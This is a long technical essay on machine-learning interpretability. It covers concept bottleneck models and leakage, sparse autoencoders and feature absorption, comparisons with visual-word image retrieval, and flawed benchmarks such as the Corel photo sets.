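Bottlenecks can reduce a network's reliance on proxy cues such as the background. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Black wings occur in many species and therefore appeared against many backgrounds, so the background was a poor cue for that concept. They don't expect this to work for every list of concepts. If all the black-winged birds had appeared in forests, the score for black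 wings could have come to depend on the forest.

### A bottleneck for image search

Two years earlier, *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) described a bottleneck for image search, which Koh and colleagues cite as a forerunner. The system replaces each picture with a caption and ten question-answer pairs. It then turns this text into a vector and compares vectors to find similar pictures. Bucher and colleagues wanted better searches and a system that people could inspect, so their work belongs to both image retrieval and interpretability.

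Searching by text alone scored 79.9, where higher is better. A comparable system using image features scored 72.7, or 75.1 with an automatic caption added. However, the test favoured text because it measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing captions that people had written for them. When the task was to list the objects in a picture, text did worse than image features, with a mean average precision of 56.0% against 61.1%. Using both gave 64.2%, so the image features contained useful information that the text left out.

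Users could change a search by editing the text. In one example, Bucher and colleagues changed "zebras" to "cows" and increased the number of animals by one, and the system returned different pictures. This is relevance feedback given in words. Koh and colleagues later made the same kind of correction to concept scores.

The text helped people find some of the system's mistakes. For 1,000 pictures, participants compared the text with the picture and judged which object labels the system would get wrong. They identified 308 of the 614 objects it missed and 213 of the 588 it wrongly reported. About 40% of their warnings were false alarms.

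### Leakage

A bottleneck explains a network only if each score contains the concept it is named after and nothing else that affects the answer. The failure of this condition is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition for leakage about the answer:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the network's representation of it, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage can also occur between concepts, if the score for "black wing" carries more information about the beak than the true wing colour does.

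Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and gave no information about the answer. A model that used the concept scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

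The extra information came from differences between the scores. A digit that isn't a 4 can still look more or less like one, and its score reflects how much. A 9 might score 0.10 and a 0 might score 0.01, which would help separate odd from even. Someone reading the explanation would see that the model relied on "is a 4" and might conclude that being a 4 mattered, even though there were no 4s.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A model given only the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the third number determines the answer when the first two have opposite signs. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third number.

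Mahinpei and colleagues tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Why leakage remained |
|---|---|
| Train the concept scores before the rest of the model | The digit model was trained this way, and its scores still varied with the shape of the digit |
| Add an unnamed score for missing concepts | The extra score didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and the named scores stayed mixed |
| Make the concept representations uncorrelated | Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other |

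Turning each score into a yes or no works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this on artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a lot of information about a picture. A yes or no also discards the model's uncertainty, which could matter to a doctor.

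A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's answer depends on its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two average scores, one for leakage about the answer and one for leakage between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed such scores for four bottleneck designs. One design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

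Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is acceptable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", for example, reptiles are hard to recognise, and a model that allows no leakage will either be less accurate or go unused. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to give the right answer when a user has corrected all the concepts. This training allows useful leakage while keeping corrections effective.

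This is a good argument about building useful models but a weaker defence of their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions, with or without leakage. But if the scores are strictly yes or no, a reader at least knows everything the last part of the model received. With leakage, the reader sees "is a 4" and doesn't know that the score also contains information about the shape of a 9.

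### Lists written by language models

Newer bottleneck models often get their concepts from a language model. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls these textual concepts. The language model describes each class, and phrases from the description, such as "a bird with bright feathers", become the concepts. A model such as CLIP can then estimate how well each phrase fits a picture, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

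This removes much of the work that limited earlier vocabularies, and adding a missing concept may take only a new phrase. But a language model's description of a class isn't evidence of what a network uses to recognise it. The description may also include things that no photograph shows, such as a parrot's ability to imitate speech.

Automatic concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicted "male" partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse, and it can occur even when a score predicts its own concept accurately. The paper's test for leakage compares two classifiers, one trained on the true concept values and the other on the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true values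 do, they must contain extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatic concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and infers that their concept lists lack information present in the pictures. Errors in the automatic labels could also lower accuracy. Concepts in specialised fields are harder to include, because somebody must be able to put them into words and the model that supplies the labels must be able to recognise them.

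### Do people have the right words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that even a complete list of human concepts wouldn't be enough to explain a network. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart and others only resemble one. They propose coining new words for these machine concepts. If researchers call a unit a "sentiment" unit, they tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the match is probably imperfect. It would also be shorter than a description and could be combined with other words.

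Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. They describe a study in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player, and selected ones that were both new to people and teachable. Schut and colleagues taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. The study shows that experts can learn some of a network's concepts that people didn't already know. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that people could learn. Weaker players might not have understood them.

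Hewitt and colleagues also tested new words in Gemma, a language model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. They trained the vector on pairs of responses to prompts containing the word, one preferred and one rejected. With a new word for "ensure", many responses reached a requested length of several hundred words, which none had done with the ordinary word. Another new word made Gemma's guesses more varied when it had to find a number between 1 and 9. Without that word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7.

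Both words taught the model a human concept. Only one experiment instead gave people a word for a concept taken from the model, using it to mean responses that Gemma rates highly. Gemma rated its own responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for an extremely "good" response in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for an extremely "not good" one. The "good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe was effusive and used rich language, while the "not good" response was a refusal to give one. Hewitt and colleagues could describe these differences in ordinary English, so the experiment shows that a new word can be convenient but not that existing words were insufficient.

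They discuss a similar objection, that a long enough description in existing words can explain any concept. They accept that this may be possible but argue that long descriptions hinder communication. Without the word "house", people could describe a house each time they wanted to mention one, but they would find it much harder to talk about houseboats.

Concepts that people can already name are enough for many audits. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a network recognises ambulances by the red cross and flashing lights or by the blue sky behind them. The auditor already has words for all of these, and the difficulty is finding out which ones the network relies on.

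Balayn and colleagues let people describe pictures in their own words because fixed lists were too coarse. An automatic labelling program had called an ambulance a "bus" and marked it as one region, without separating its stripes or lights. In their method, a standard technique highlights the parts of each picture that most affected the network's answer, and online workers name what they see there. The names go into a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept. An auditor can then test combinations of concepts, such as an orange stripe and a light but no chassis.

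The same table can help someone with no particular suspicion, because it shows which named features go with each answer. But if the network relied on a faint texture that none of the workers noticed, the table would have no column for it.

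## Can concepts be discovered without choosing them first?

Some algorithms find recurring patterns in unlabelled data, which people then name. These may include patterns that nobody had noticed and so could not have listed in advance. Image search researchers used this approach to find visual words, which are clusters of similar image patches. Interpretability researchers now use it with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary.

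Sparse autoencoders find many patterns that people can name. But which patterns they find depends on the dictionary's size and on the random numbers that training starts from. An entry that looks like "animal" may also not respond to dogs. So far, sparse autoencoders have been more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of than for detecting ones that people already had in mind.

### Searching a film with visual words

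Sivic and Zisserman (2003), in *Video Google*, wanted people to be able to search a film for an object as quickly as they search the web for a word. The user outlines an object in one frame, such as a poster, and the system finds other frames that show it. Frames don't come divided into words, so Sivic and Zisserman made a substitute:

1. Find distinctive regions in each frame, such as corners and high-contrast blobs. A typical frame has about 1,600.
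2. Describe each region with 128 numbers, which mainly record the directions of its edges.
3. Sort the descriptions from part of the film into clusters. Each cluster is a visual word.
4. Replace every region in the film with the word for the nearest cluster, and count how often each word occurs in each frame.

The clustering method, k-means, starts with $k$ provisional centres chosen at random. It assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptions, and repeats both steps until little changes. This reduces

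$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - m_{a(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a description and $m_{a(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Sivic and Zisserman sorted about 200,000 descriptions into roughly 16,000 visual words this way.

A word that occurs in nearly every frame is little help in finding a poster. The system therefore weights its counts as text search engines do, by term frequency and inverse document frequency (tf-idf). In its usual form, the weight of word $i$ in frame $d$ is

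$$t_i = \frac{n_{id}}{n_d}\,\ln\frac{N}{N_i},$$

where $n_{id}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the frame, $n_d$ is the number of words in the frame, $N$ is the number of frames and $N_i$ is the number of frames that contain the word. Suppose a frame has 1,000 words and the film has 4,000 frames. A word that occurs five times in the frame and appears in 40 frames has a weight of 0.005 × ln 100, or about 0.023. A word that occurs 20 times in the frame but appears in 3,600 frames has a weight of only 0.002. The system ranks frames by the angle between their weights and the query's, then moves frames up the list if the matching regions have a similar arrangement.

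Sivic and Zisserman tested the visual words on 164 frames from *Run Lola Run*, which showed 19 places from different viewpoints. The ranking was perfect for 17 of the places, and using words was no less accurate than comparing the descriptions directly. A search for a poster returned 20 frames, all containing it. The same words worked on another film, *Groundhog Day*, where a search for one object returned 73 frames. The object appeared in 53 of them, including the first 26.

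### Why visual words were not concepts

A single visual word could cover unrelated things. The descriptions left out colour and recorded mostly edges, so the corner of a poster and the corner of a window could belong to the same cluster. Sivic and Zisserman found that the most common words came from clusters of more than 3,000 regions and caused false matches throughout the picture. They discarded the most common 5% of words and the rarest 10%, then used the arrangement of the regions to reject most of the remaining false matches.

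The same part of an object could also produce different words. Suppose each patch is described by a single measurement, and three clusters have centres at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the rim of a lamp measures 0.49 in one frame and 0.51 in the next, its closest centre changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and so its word changes too. An unrelated patch that measures 0.69 is also closest to 0.6, so it gets the word that the rim has in the second frame.

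The number of words was also a free choice. Sivic and Zisserman picked the number that gave the best search results, ran k-means several times from different random starts, and kept the best run. A different number would have divided the patches differently, and no fact about posters or lamps would have shown which division was right. Sivic and Zisserman did not claim that their vocabulary would suit all images.

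These flaws did little harm to target search. A poster produces nearly the same combination of words whenever it appears, so a system can recognise the combination even though no single word means "poster".

Later systems kept more of the detail that clustering discards. With soft assignment, a patch near a boundary counts partly towards each of the nearby words. Fisher vectors also record how a picture's patches differ from the centre of each cluster. For cluster $k$ and a picture with $T$ patches, the main part of the Fisher vector is

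$$g_k = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_{tk}\,\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $x_t$ describes patch $t$, $\gamma_{tk}$ is the share of that patch assigned to the cluster, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the cluster's centre and spread, and $w_k$ is its share of all patches. If the centre is 0.50 and a picture's patches measure 0.55 and 0.60, a count records only that there are two of them. The Fisher vector also records that they lie above the centre.

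Both techniques made searches more accurate but did not make the individual numbers easier to name. With 64 clusters and 128 measurements, this part of a Fisher vector has 8,192 numbers, each an average offset along one measurement of edges.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This can work if each input contains only a few of the concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions.

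Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $f$ of responses, one for each entry in the dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the responses:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one entry. The loss is

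$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the responses, so training favours solutions in which few entries respond. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, the autoencoder could make a direction ten times longer and its response ten times smaller, which would reduce the penalty on large responses and change nothing else. A newer design, TopK, replaces this penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest responses to each input.

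An entry gets its name from the inputs it responds to most strongly. Even when all of those inputs fit the name, the entry may fail to respond to others that fit it just as well.

### Why an "animal" entry may ignore dogs

The penalty itself can cause such failures. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a vector $p$ and "dog" by a vector $c$, both of length one and at right angles to each other. A picture of a horse has the activation $p$, and a picture of a dog has $p + c$ because a dog is also an animal. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations perfectly.

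| Picture | Entries $p$ and $c$ | Entries $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | "Animal" 1, "dog" 0, penalty 1 | "Animal" 1, "dog" 0, penalty 1 |
| Dog | "Animal" 1, "dog" 1, penalty 2 | "Animal" 0, "dog" 1.41, penalty 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "dog" entry includes the animal direction, so the "animal" entry need not activate on dogs. To compute the "animal" entry's value, the encoder subtracts how far an activation lies along $c$ from how far it lies along $p$, which gives 1 for the horse and 0 for the dog. Training favours this dictionary because its penalty is lower, but anyone who relied on the "animal" entry would conclude that the picture of the dog showed no animal.

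Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss whenever one concept always comes with another. Their proof uses a merged direction longer than one, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. With a direction of length one, it would fall only to 1.41. They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data built from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. Even when the narrower concept came with the broader one just 95% of the time, the broader concept's entry responded at 0.67 to the two together, compared with 1 to the broader concept alone.

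"A is for Absorption" looks for absorption in real language models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an entry seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its responses that are right with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't respond to "short", although the model knew which letter "short" starts with. An entry for forms of the word "short" responded instead.

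Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" entry, and the model's preference for "S" as the first letter dropped sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect when they first removed the part of the entry that lay along the "starts with S" direction. The "short" entry must therefore have been supplying the first-letter information.

Absorption occurred in every language model dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer entries per input. None of the published dictionaries had single entries that identified first letters as well as an ordinary probe did. TopK autoencoders were also affected, because merging two concepts uses one of the $k$ permitted responses instead of two.

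Absorption is a troublesome form of feature splitting, in which a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a large dictionary. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". A reader can find and combine these two entries, but it is much harder to guess that "starts with S" has an exception for "short".

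Image search systems used an ontology to count "dog" as a sign of "animal". Someone using a sparse autoencoder could do the same, but would first have to find out which narrower features had absorbed the broader concept.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Larger dictionaries can also combine independent concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries might have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would need two responses. A dictionary with nine entries could instead have one for each combination, so every input would need only one response, but there would be no entry for "blue".

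Leask and colleagues looked for such differences in eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary rebuilt activations better with the new entries, it must have been missing information they carried. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding entries like these tended to improve the reconstruction.

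They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries to test whether entries could be broken down further. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

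These results are strong evidence that making a dictionary bigger will not produce a complete list of basic concepts. The small dictionaries were incomplete, and many entries in the large ones were combinations of concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that works best for the task, as Sivic and Zisserman did with visual words.

Changing only the random seed, which determines an autoencoder's initial weights, can also change the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, then matched their entries one to one. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. By this measure, the autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 entries for the small Pythia model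 and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of one dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the other eight. Some entries without a close match had clear descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. On average, though, entries that appeared in more runs were easier to describe.

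How much the dictionaries disagree depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Older autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier work found that smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their entries. Longer training also increased the overlap. Still, a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because another run might have found it.

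Two runs that agree could also both be wrong about the network's concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length account of deep learning theory, gives one reason. Without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. A dictionary trained on pictures in which every sunset had an orange disc could not reliably separate the sunset from the disc. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test on artificial data with known features, in which autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

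### Do sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes?

A dictionary can still be useful if its entries only approximate a network's true concepts. A detector built from a few of those entries might need fewer labels or be less likely to pick up proxy cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page.

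They compared probes trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations with probes trained on a dictionary's responses to the same texts. The dictionary probes used only the 16 or 128 entries whose average responses differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on a validation set, then measured its accuracy on separate test examples. Someone who wanted the best detector and didn't care how it worked would choose the same way.

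Adding dictionary probes to the available methods slightly lowered average accuracy when there were plenty of examples. Adding them didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French texts.

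An earlier report had found a small advantage for dictionary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the difference to how much of a text the probes used. Their own probes used only the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and dictionary probes did better than ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. When dictionary probes could use the strongest response anywhere in the text, they did better on 19.6% of the 60 tasks tried. That figure fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes also had a good way to combine information from the whole text.

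They also compared eight autoencoder designs released over about 14 months. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, suggests that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations may be a poor measure of progress on practical tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set.

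Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the prompts from other sources. No single dictionary entry could fit the training examples, but a combination of about 20 could. That combination also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the prompts from other sources. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse, so the autoencoder must have discarded some of the information that the probes use.

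Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no such concept and the linear probe might have been combining many narrower ones. In either case, the probe was the better detector, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. It still saw promise in the method, and named Matryoshka autoencoders, which use a modified loss, as a promising response to absorption. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that it could test on concrete tasks.

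These comparisons are good evidence about detection because the ordinary probes were strong and the tasks had right answers. They don't cover cases where a researcher starts without a concept to label.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher hasn't chosen the concepts in advance. In the negative studies, the researcher specified a concept and tested whether a method could detect it or make a model express it. An ordinary probe has an advantage at detection because it uses the original activation, while the autoencoder's reconstruction has lost some information. But a probe can't produce a list of concepts that the researcher hasn't specified.

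In one successful use, researchers started with news headlines and data on how much readers engaged with them. They trained an autoencoder on vectors representing the headlines, selected the entries that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

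The reliability of the entries matters less here because researchers can test a hypothesis without them. An entry that responds to only some headlines about protest can still lead researchers to suspect that mentions of protest attract readers. They can then label headlines for protest and compare the readership figures.

In a second example, a language model followed a line of verse ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Researchers using a method closely related to sparse autoencoders found that entries for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations supported the idea. Researchers could have found the same thing with a probe for "rabbit", but only if they had thought to test for that word.

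Other researchers have used the approach to compare models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an autoencoder on vectors for words in context, together with the probabilities that language models assign to those words, to find groups of similar cases where one model does better than another. Peng and colleagues report that it found the larger of two OLMo 2 models to be better at old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". They also describe autoencoders that found protein features associated with heat resistance, and others that showed that people's ratings of chatbot answers sometimes favoured toxic ones.

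*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the usual order for building a concept bottleneck. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features, without labels, and uses CLIP's text vectors to give each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary a name from a large vocabulary. It then trains a classifier on the named entries. Nobody has to decide beforehand which concepts the classifier will need. But the names still come from a list, so an entry for horizontal lines could be named "crosswalk" if the vocabulary had nothing closer.

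Colin and colleagues' clicking task provides more direct evidence about vision, because it showed that people can learn the patterns behind an autoencoder's entries. It didn't test whether the networks used those patterns to produce their answers.

The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't fit every result. Peng and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both mention encouraging work in which autoencoders helped remove a known concept from an image generator. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary to find an unexpected flaw in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, so a dictionary entry that mostly responded to punctuation could distinguish the two. The researchers also found this flaw with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens in other texts it scored highest.

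The dictionary still made the flaw easy to notice. Similarly, an autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They corrected these differences before comparing the methods, and the correction may have helped the ordinary probes.

Even for discovery, a dictionary is limited to the concepts it contains. Many entries appear in just one training run, so a researcher looking for unexpected biases could train several autoencoders and examine all their dictionaries. This should turn up more possible biases, but finding no bias would not show that the model has none.

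### How alike are the two methods?

Visual words and sparse autoencoders solve versions of the same mathematical problem, approximating a vector $x$ by $D\alpha$, where the columns of $D$ are the cluster centres or the dictionary's directions. In k-means, $\alpha$ contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so each patch gets one word. A sparse autoencoder allows several nonzero entries of different sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* connects sparse autoencoders with older sparse coding of images and sound. The comparison with visual words is an inference, but the shared mathematics supports it.

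In both cases, training rewards a good approximation regardless of meaning. The boundary between two visual words falls halfway between their centres, even if this assigns similar patches of a lamp's rim to different words. An "animal" entry can stop responding to dogs because this lowers a penalty. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, so different random starts can produce different dictionaries.

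The methods differ mainly in what they start from. Image patches with similar edges have similar descriptions, whether they come from a lamp or a window. A network trained on labels or captions has already had to separate many things that differ in meaning, so patterns in its activations are more likely to correspond to concepts. Peng and colleagues mention early sparse autoencoders trained directly on images, whose entries represented things like edges. Later ones trained on a language model's activations had entries for "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". The method was much the same, so most of the difference probably came from the data.

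This is a good reason to expect more from sparse autoencoders than from visual words. But the network's groupings may not match the ones people use. An accurate dictionary for the classifier that grouped lizards with fruits might have an entry that responds to both. Someone who saw only lizards among the pictures that activate it most strongly would probably label it "lizard".

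## How should a claim to have found a concept be tested?

Someone who labels a dictionary entry "lizard" after looking at its top pictures also makes a claim about all the other pictures. Image retrieval researchers made many such claims and often tested them on collections that were too easy. Their systems then did badly when users tried them on their own photographs. Interpretability researchers have begun to find similar faults in their own tests.

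Researchers exposed these faults with four simple checks. They compared a method with a more basic one, tried it on data from another source, added examples that almost fit the concept, or changed the network and measured the effect. Each check has overturned at least one conclusion that looked sound. There is less direct evidence that researchers should also state who will use the concept and for what.

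### Easy pictures and flattering choices

The Corel stock photographs came on more than 800 CDs, each with 100 pictures on one theme, and researchers often treated the themes as the right answers. *Performance Evaluation of Relevance Feedback Methods* (Huiskes and Lew, 2008) reports that most groups picked 50, 20 or even fewer themes, usually without giving a reason.

Müller, Marchand-Maillet and Pun (2002), in *The truth about Corel*, showed that the results of a single system could change depending on which themes researchers included, which pictures they used as queries and which measure they reported.

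The number of themes matters because it sets the level of guessing. A program that ranks pictures at random will be right 5% of the time with 20 equal themes, but only about 0.1% of the time with 800. The measure matters because a search can do well in one respect and badly in another. If $V$ is the set of relevant pictures in the collection and $A$ is the set the system returns, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|V|}.$$

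Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of castles, and a system returns 20 pictures, 15 of which show castles. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 15%. Returning the whole collection would raise recall to 100% but make the search useless.

Westerveld and de Vries (2003), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data*, give figures that show how much the choice of queries can matter. They used every picture from 39 Corel themes as a query and calculated the mean average precision for each theme. It was 0.36 for English pub signs, 0.31 for Arabian horses and 0.05 for Namibia. The average was 0.23 over the ten easiest themes and 0.06 over the ten hardest, so a researcher could have reported either figure for the same system and collection.

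They then kept only every tenth picture, which left ten per theme. With the same settings, the overall score rose from 0.12 to 0.24. Much of this rise probably came from the smaller themes rather than from better recognition. If a query picture stays in the collection and comes first in its own results, it adds 1/10 to the average precision when its theme has ten pictures, but only 1/100 when its theme has a hundred. That would explain 0.09 of the 0.12 increase.

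Matching backgrounds also contributed to the high score for horses, because photographers often took all the pictures for a Corel theme in one or a few places. Westerveld and de Vries split a horse picture into horse and grass, searched with each part separately, and concluded that their system was identifying the green background. They warn that someone who tests a system on Corel may think it can find horses, tropical fish and pub signs when it has learned to find grass with yellow flowers, dark sea and clear blue sky. The same method scored only 0.03 on a video collection from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC).

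Easy data was still useful for comparing settings. Westerveld and de Vries could show that adding colour significantly improved results on the Corel pictures, but scores on the TREC video were too low to tell one setting from another. They left open the question of which collections and tasks would be both realistic and manageable.

### One dog, a thousand pictures

After finding no search tool that worked for pictures of a family dog, Pavlidis wrote a simple program to see what was going wrong. It used eight features based on published methods, though it didn't copy any of them exactly. Pavlidis gave it a picture of the dog and searched three collections of increasing size.

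When the collection held only the seven pictures used to design the program, the results looked impressive. With 307 pictures, a house in winter appeared among the dogs, and with 1,049 the results were worse again. Pavlidis then removed the seven original pictures but left other photographs of the same dog in the collection, and the program found none of them. Pavlidis offers the experiment only as an illustration, since testing one program on one dog can't show that every published method would fail this way. But it does show that the good results in the larger collections had depended on the seven design pictures.

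*A Set of Images for Testing CBIR Techniques* (Pavlidis, 2008) later presented eleven pictures chosen to expose such errors. One shows the dog, and another is a brightened copy of that picture. The copy's colour histogram is closer to that of a third picture, a landscape, than to the original's. Any reasonable method should rate the two dog pictures as more alike than either is to the landscape. A harder comparison uses a picture of the same dog in another pose and one of the background without the dog.

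Two quite different methods passed the easier comparison and failed the harder one. The first counted types of brightness pattern in small squares, and the second matched distinctive points in the pictures. An empty background, such as a field of grass with no horse in it, is a near-miss negative because it shares the likely proxy cue with the concept but lacks the concept. A set of Corel themes would rarely include such a picture.

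### Who decides which pictures are relevant?

To measure precision and recall, someone must decide which pictures are relevant before the search. In *Benchmarking Without Ground Truth*, Santini (2006) questioned whether anyone could do this for images in general. Santini also co-wrote the 2000 review that defined the semantic gap in terms of a user in a given situation.

According to Santini, a fixed set of right answers depends on two assumptions. The first is that everybody would sort the collection the same way, although a botanist and a layperson would divide pictures of plants very differently. The second is that people's requests match the categories used for sorting. If a collection is divided into indoor and outdoor scenes and then by object, the labels won't identify the pictures with a cloudy sky, since some indoor scenes may show one through a window. A system designed around the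 test's categories will also have an advantage over one designed for other requests.

Relevance is generally more stable for text than for pictures. The word "dog" narrows a document's subject to some extent, and the surrounding words usually show which sense is meant. A picture has many qualities that could be relevant, and Huiskes and Lew point out that different ones may matter in each search. The difference is one of degree, though. Pavlidis notes that it is fairer to compare image search with searching text for a concept instead of a word, which computers in 2008 did not do particularly well either. A search for stories about a dog named Lucy could return a page by someone who had spent the weekend with Lucy and owned a dog named Kyler.

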